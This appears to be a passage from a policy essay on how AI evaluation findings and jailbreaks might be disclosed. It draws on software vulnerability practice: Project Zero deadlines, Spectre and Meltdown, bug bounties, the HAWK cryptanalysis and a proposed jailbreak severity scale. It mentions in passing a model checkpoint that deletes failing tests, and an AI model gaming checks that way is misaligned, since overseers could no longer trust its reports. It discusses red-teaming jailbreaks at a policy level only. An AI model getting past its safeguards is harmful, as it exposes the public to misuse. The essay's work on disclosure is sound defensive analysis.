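Researchers have begun to propose such rules for AI, though mostly for academic work. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) cites PREP-Eval, a protocol by Carro, Burnell and colleagues for preregistering and reporting AI evaluations. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that journals and conferences encourage or require registration, and make authors who did not register explain why. It also recommends that reviewers ask how many configurations the researchers tried. *Reproducibility* (2025) calls for a mandate across AI research, but acknowledges that publishers and reviewers would need to agree to it.

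All of these proposals rely on the method journal editors announced in 2004, which was to make registration a condition of publication. That method works only on people who need to publish in journals, and a developer testing its own model before release doesn't need to. The proposals could still help indirectly, by getting researchers used to registering their tests before they go to work for developers and evaluators.

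*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets criteria for how developers should report chemical and biological tests in the documents they publish with a model. For some criteria, a general statement about a group of tests is enough. This keeps reports to a manageable length, but a reader may not learn that one test in the group departed from the usual method. A reporting standard also applies only to the tests that a developer decides to report. In the antidepressant data, it would have addressed the 11 misleading articles but not the 22 missing trials.

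Registration also takes time. *Reproducibility* cites a survey in which researchers said registering their studies had added stress and lengthened their projects, although they recommended it overall. An academic can usually tolerate a delay of a few weeks, but an evaluator with one week of access would have to register a reusable protocol before the developer hands over the model.

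## Comparison with the disclosure of security flaws

People who find flaws in software usually publish within about three months, much sooner than drug companies do. They follow customs they worked out with software companies, largely without a regulator. They also had to work out how to publish findings that criminals could use, a problem that drug trials rarely raise.

### From a private report to a public record

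Publishing a flaw immediately helps attackers. But if the company that makes the software (the vendor) controls the timing, it may never fix the flaw. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise, and it usually goes like this:

1. The finder sends the vendor a private report with enough detail to reproduce the flaw.
2. The vendor acknowledges the report and checks whether the flaw is real.
3. The vendor writes a fix, sometimes with the finder's help, and releases it to users.
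4. If a deadline passes before the fix is ready, the finder can publish anyway.
5. The published flaw gets a CVE number, which identifies it in a shared public catalogue, and usually a severity score from 0 to 10 under a standard called CVSS.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used products, popularised a 90-day deadline for vendors to fix a flaw before its details are published. From 2021, if a vendor met the deadline, the team waited 30 days after the fix before publishing, so that users had time to install it. It could also extend the deadline by up to 14 days for a vendor that promised a fix within that time. The deadline is seven days for flaws that attackers are already using.

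AI is shortening these periods. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced that Project Zero would now publish every flaw 90 days after reporting it, fixed or not. The limit falls to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. She dropped the extra 30 days because attackers with AI can work out a flaw from its fix almost immediately. Project Zero chose gradual cuts partly because vendors warned that some of them would give up on a deadline they could not meet.

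Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's 90-day limit for flaws it finds in other people's software. From January 2027, vendors will get 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. Project Zero does not vary its deadline by severity, because attackers are as likely to discover a minor flaw as a major one. Anthropic's approach makes more sense for a volunteer project that has received 50 reports and must decide which to fix first.

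### Whether deadlines speed up fixes

For more than a decade before Project Zero, Google's researchers let vendors decide when flaws were disclosed. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came (Project Zero, 2019). Vendors have done much better since. Between February 2015, when Project Zero introduced its 14-day extension, and July 2025, it counted 1,927 flaws. Vendors fixed 1,629 (85%) within 90 days and another 238 during the extension, so Project Zero published only 60 (3%) without a fix. One vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates.

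The share of flaws fixed during the extension is the best evidence that vendors work towards the deadline. Of the 298 flaws that remained on day 90, vendors fixed 80% within the next two weeks. If they had kept fixing the same fraction of the remaining flaws each day as before, they would have fixed about 25%. However, Project Zero offered the extension only when a fix was nearly ready.

All these figures come from Project Zero and have no comparison group, so vendors may have become faster for other reasons. Project Zero also acknowledges that some vendors fix the flaws it reports before flaws that other people reported without a deadline. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from delaying fixes for other, possibly worse, flaws.

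### Announcing that a flaw exists

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it announces each flaw about a week after reporting it. The announcement gives the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details (Willis, 2025). The main purpose is to warn companies that build the faulty component into their own products, because they often learn about a fix late. The trial was still running in November 2026, when Project Zero listed flaws it had reported to Apple on 30 October, with a deadline of 28 January.

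Some vendors may get unwelcome attention for flaws that only they can fix. Willis replies that everyone now expects complex software to have flaws, so news of one should not alarm anyone. The security writer Bruce Schneier had "mixed feelings" about the trial, according to *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (Schneier on Security, 2025).

An AI evaluator could publish a similar notice, such as "Fault in an unreleased OpenAI model, reported 10 March, details due 8 June". If OpenAI retrained the model and released it in May, readers would still learn in June what had gone wrong. OpenAI's contracts currently forbid such a notice without permission. Developers might also fear the reaction, since people aren't yet as used to faults in AI models as to software updates. A notice that mentioned biological weapons would make headlines even if the fault was minor.

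### How the Spectre and Meltdown secret broke

Spectre and Meltdown are flaws in computer processors. To save time, a processor carries out some instructions before it knows whether it will need them, and this leaves traces that a malicious program can use to read passwords and other secrets. Project Zero reported the flaws to Intel, AMD and Arm in June 2017, and other researchers found them independently. Many companies had to know about the flaws because repairs required changes to operating systems, browsers and cloud services as well as processors. The companies planned to disclose the flaws together on 9 January 2018.

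Linux, however, is developed in public. In late 2017, outsiders noticed its programmers rushing through a large change to how the system protects its memory, with little explanation. Just after Christmas, an AMD engineer proposed exempting his company's chips from the change. He explained that AMD's chips did not let programs reach protected memory speculatively, which gave readers a strong clue to the flaw in Intel's. The Register, a technology news site, reported an Intel design flaw on 2 January. Google and the others published the next day, six days earlier than planned.

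The repair revealed the flaws without anyone leaking them. Secrets also become harder to keep as more organisations share them. If 30 companies each have an independent 2% chance of revealing something, the chance that at least one will is about 45%. But keeping the group small harms those left out. Intel later told Congress that it had not warned the US government's computer emergency team before the flaws became public. Some smaller cloud companies had to start their repairs after attackers could already read about the flaws.

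Project Zero usually refuses to share its reports with third parties. It has seen such arrangements lead to leaks, slower fixes and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. Spectre and Meltdown stayed secret for 216 days, the longest of the ten exceptions it lists.

A jailbreak that works on several developers' models would create the same difficulty. All the developers would need to know about it, and the first to block it might reveal it, because users would notice that developer's model suddenly refusing one kind of harmless request. An attacker could then try similar requests on the other models.

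### Bug bounties that buy silence

Many companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Public programmes accept reports from anyone, while private ones invite selected people and often forbid them to publish without the company's consent. If the company never consents, the finder gets paid, but neither the public nor other companies with the same flaw learn of it.

Anthropic tells participants in its bounty that it supports their right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. But it also asks them not to reveal even "the existence" of a flaw until they have its written confirmation. It sets no deadline for that confirmation, although it does set deadlines for the vendors whose software it examines. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) likewise covers flaws that OpenAI finds in other companies' software, not faults in its own models.

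Anthropic's newer programme for reporting hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open. Anyone can take part without an NDA, publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and tell other developers whose models have the same weakness. The programme doesn't pay for reports. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* praises these terms but notes that they don't cover jailbreaks involving biological or chemical weapons, and that most developers exclude jailbreaks from their reporting programmes entirely.

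A person who dislikes a bug bounty's terms can often refuse the money, examine the same product and publish independently. Someone testing an unreleased model has no such choice, because the developer controls the only copies.

### The flaws that Claude finds

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected organisations its Mythos models to find and fix security flaws. Partners initially worked under confidentiality agreements. According to Tech Brew, Anthropic said the partners had asked for the agreements and that it later loosened them so important information could spread. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that financial regulators had privately pressed for wider sharing.

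Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and publishes running totals. These cover Mythos Preview and other Claude models.

| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
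| Fixed | 629 |

The reported flaws include 3,225 that Anthropic sent directly to maintainers without the outside check, sometimes at the maintainers' request. Anthropic warns that these may include false alarms.

Maintainers had fixed only 12% of the reported flaws. Many of the reports were recent, so this figure cannot be compared with Project Zero's, but it shows why Anthropic has struggled to keep to its deadline. In June VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, pointed out that ten findings had passed the 90-day limit without publication and that 168 more would reach it within a month. In November Anthropic acknowledged that some serious flaws were still unpublished after their deadline, and gave the maintainers another 30 days.

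Anthropic had a good reason to hesitate. Publishing hundreds of unfixed flaws at once would be far more dangerous than publishing a handful, because AI can do much of the work of turning them into attacks. Writing about a handful of flaws, Project Zero argues that publishing an unfixed one does little harm, since attackers need more work to use it and already have similar flaws to choose from. But when a finder repeatedly misses its own deadline for publishing, maintainers have less reason to hurry.

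### Sealed commitments

Anthropic's public ledger had 7,349 entries by early November. Each contains a hash of a document describing one flaw, like the hashes Anthropic published in April. According to *About this dashboard*, the document includes the project's name, the location of the flaw and the steps to reproduce it. Until Anthropic notifies the project's maintainer, the public sees only the hash and a date. Anthropic then adds severity ratings. When the disclosure period ends, it names the project and releases the document so readers can check it against the hash.

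The ledger reduces the uncertainty that Dye described, because readers can count the sealed entries and ask why some remain sealed.

The system has two weak points. The commitment date comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared, so outsiders can prove a hash existed by a certain date only if somebody saved a copy of the ledger. Anthropic can also withdraw an entry before revealing it. Most withdrawals are probably mistakes or duplicates, but readers cannot tell these from withdrawals made to keep a real flaw secret.

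An AI evaluator could seal its private report on an unreleased model in the same way. If the developer later allowed publication, readers could confirm that the evaluator had not softened the text in the meantime.

### The HAWK disclosure

HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message or website is genuine. It was designed to resist attack by future quantum computers. Working with Mythos Preview, an Anthropic researcher who did not specialize in this kind of cryptography found a much faster attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the company sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June and published it on 28 July. It also gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners.

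HAWK's designers had published its smallest version as a practice target. The attack cut the expected work of breaking that version from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. It also weakened the larger versions, though they remained far too hard to break. Restoring their intended strength would have made HAWK too inefficient to compete, so the designers withdrew it on 29 July, about 17 hours after the announcement. Qtonic Quantum Research Team (2026), from a company that sells security assessments, points out that the designers had already had weeks to check the attack.

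This was coordinated disclosure under nearly ideal conditions. Nobody was using HAWK, so no users needed protection while the designers considered their response. A cryptographer confirmed the result within about five hours without access to Mythos Preview, because anyone could follow the mathematics and the attack ran from start to finish. Outsiders could also refute bad claims. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) describes using AI to show that another proposed attack on HAWK, published in June, rested on a faulty assumption.

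The weakness in HAWK would probably not have stayed secret much longer. Another researcher had drafted a weaker attack with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 by 17 July, and a person reached results similar to Anthropic's later in the week of the announcement, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, said three or four earlier attacks had come very close. This supports Anthropic's and Project Zero's case for shorter deadlines.

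Checking a flaw may become harder than finding it. Anthropic announced a second result the same day, an attack on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher. Mythos Preview developed the attack in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

When Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, officials and Anthropic had no agreed way to describe how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic then proposed a scale that it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale rates a jailbreak on four criteria. The table applies them to Amazon's finding, using the evidence available after Anthropic's tests.

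| Criterion | What earns a high score | Amazon's finding | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | It helps even experts work much faster than existing tools allow | Low | Older public models found the same flaws and produced the same attack code |
| Breadth | It works for many different offensive tasks | Probably low | Anthropic says it opened up one borderline kind of task, but no outsider has published a wider test |
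| Ease of weaponisation | It works within one or two tries and needs little skill | Unclear | Nobody has published the number of attempts, and the model wrote attack code for only one flaw |
| Discoverability | The technique is already widely known | Moderate | It was not public, but Amazon found it within days of the launch |

On this evidence, the finding was minor. But on 12 June officials had no neutral comparison with older models, so they could not have filled in the first row. With the scale, they would at least have known to ask for that comparison.

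The companies drafting the scale all have an interest in it. Anthropic had just lost two products for more than two weeks, and a scale that rates Amazon's finding as minor supports its complaint. Amazon made the finding and is also an investor in Anthropic. Microsoft and Google sell models that may one day receive a score. These four companies know more about jailbreaks than almost anyone else, so it makes sense to include them, but somebody without a product that could be scored should do the scoring. In November the Frontier Model Forum, also an industry group, proposed a rating modelled on CVSS that grades capability gains, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

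The choice of baseline could make jailbreak scores misleading. IT Brief New Zealand describes an example from Anthropic's draft involving Log4Shell, a severe flaw that became public in 2021. A jailbreak that helped someone find the flaw before then would have scored very high, but one that finds it today adds nothing because ordinary scanners can find it too. This approach is sensible for a single flaw, but if the baseline includes rival AI models, each jailbreak will score lower as those models become more dangerous, even though the total danger is rising. A developer could also defend weak safeguards by pointing to a competitor's weaker ones. Every score should therefore come with a date and a list of the models used for comparison.

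Anthropic's June outline also gives no formula for combining the four scores. Suppose, on a scale of 0 to 10, a jailbreak gets 10 for capability gain, 1 for breadth, 2 for ease and 1 for discoverability. The average of 3.5 sounds mild, but a hostile government with skilled staff may need the jailbreak for only one dangerous task, so officials should see all four scores.

### Where the comparison breaks down

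A vendor can usually remove a software flaw without making the product noticeably worse. A dangerous ability in an AI model is harder to remove, because defenders and attackers use the same skill to find flaws. Developers can add classifiers or restrict access, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but the ability remains. A developer that has released the weights can't recall them.

When a disclosure deadline passes, a security researcher can publish the full details because this pushes the vendor to release a fix. Publishing a method for getting a model's help with a dangerous virus would also put pressure on the developer, but perhaps nobody could protect the public in time. For such findings, evaluators should publish the result at the deadline but not the method. Willis made the same distinction when he called Project Zero's early announcements "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers".

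Outsiders also can't reproduce a finding about an unreleased model. Curl's maintainers could check the Mythos report because they had the code. If an evaluator reports that a model checkpoint deletes failing tests, only the developer can confirm it, and the evidence may be lost when the developer discards that checkpoint. Developers could keep the checkpoint until the disclosure deadline and let a second evaluator repeat the test.

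Keeping a jailbreak secret is safer before a model's release, because attackers cannot jailbreak a model that only its developer has unless they steal it or break into the developer's systems. With software that is on sale, attackers can examine it and find an undisclosed flaw themselves, which is the main reason for short disclosure deadlines. A developer can therefore reasonably ask for more than 30 days before anyone publishes the details of a jailbreak. The case for delay is weaker for findings about a model's abilities, since rivals may soon build models with the same abilities, and the people who need to prepare, such as software maintainers and health officials, work outside the company.

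The greatest difference is in bargaining power. Project Zero can set a disclosure deadline and keep to it because it needs no permission to examine Apple's software. An evaluator needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, so a deadline for disclosing the findings would have to be set in the contract before testing began, or in law.

### Proposals for reporting AI flaws

Anthropic has suggested that developers share significant risks and remedies with each other, and its *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* cites coordinated disclosure as a precedent. Such sharing would help with jailbreaks that work on several models, but it would leave the public out. The Spectre and Meltdown case also suggests that a large group of companies would struggle to keep a serious secret for long.

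*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, makes a broader proposal for a standard form for reporting AI flaws, programmes at every developer that accept reports of more than conventional security bugs, and a shared centre that passes reports to everyone affected. Even without the centre, a standard form that required the model version, the settings and the number of attempts would make it harder to repeat a finding without the conditions it was tested under.

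Researchers who report flaws also need legal protection. Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 criminalises unauthorised access to computers and has no general defence for well-meant research. In the United States, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts getting around digital locks, with temporary exemptions that officials reconsider every three years. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research, reported in September that a clause to reform the British act was under consideration and that four American exemptions were up for renewal.

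These laws cover only part of the problem for AI researchers, because testing safeguards often breaks a developer's terms of use, and the developer can then close the researcher's account. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbour", in which developers would promise not to sue or ban people who test their models in good faith and follow agreed rules. That would protect someone who tests a model after its release. A tester with early access would also need a contract that permits publication, because a promise not to close an account doesn't override an NDA.
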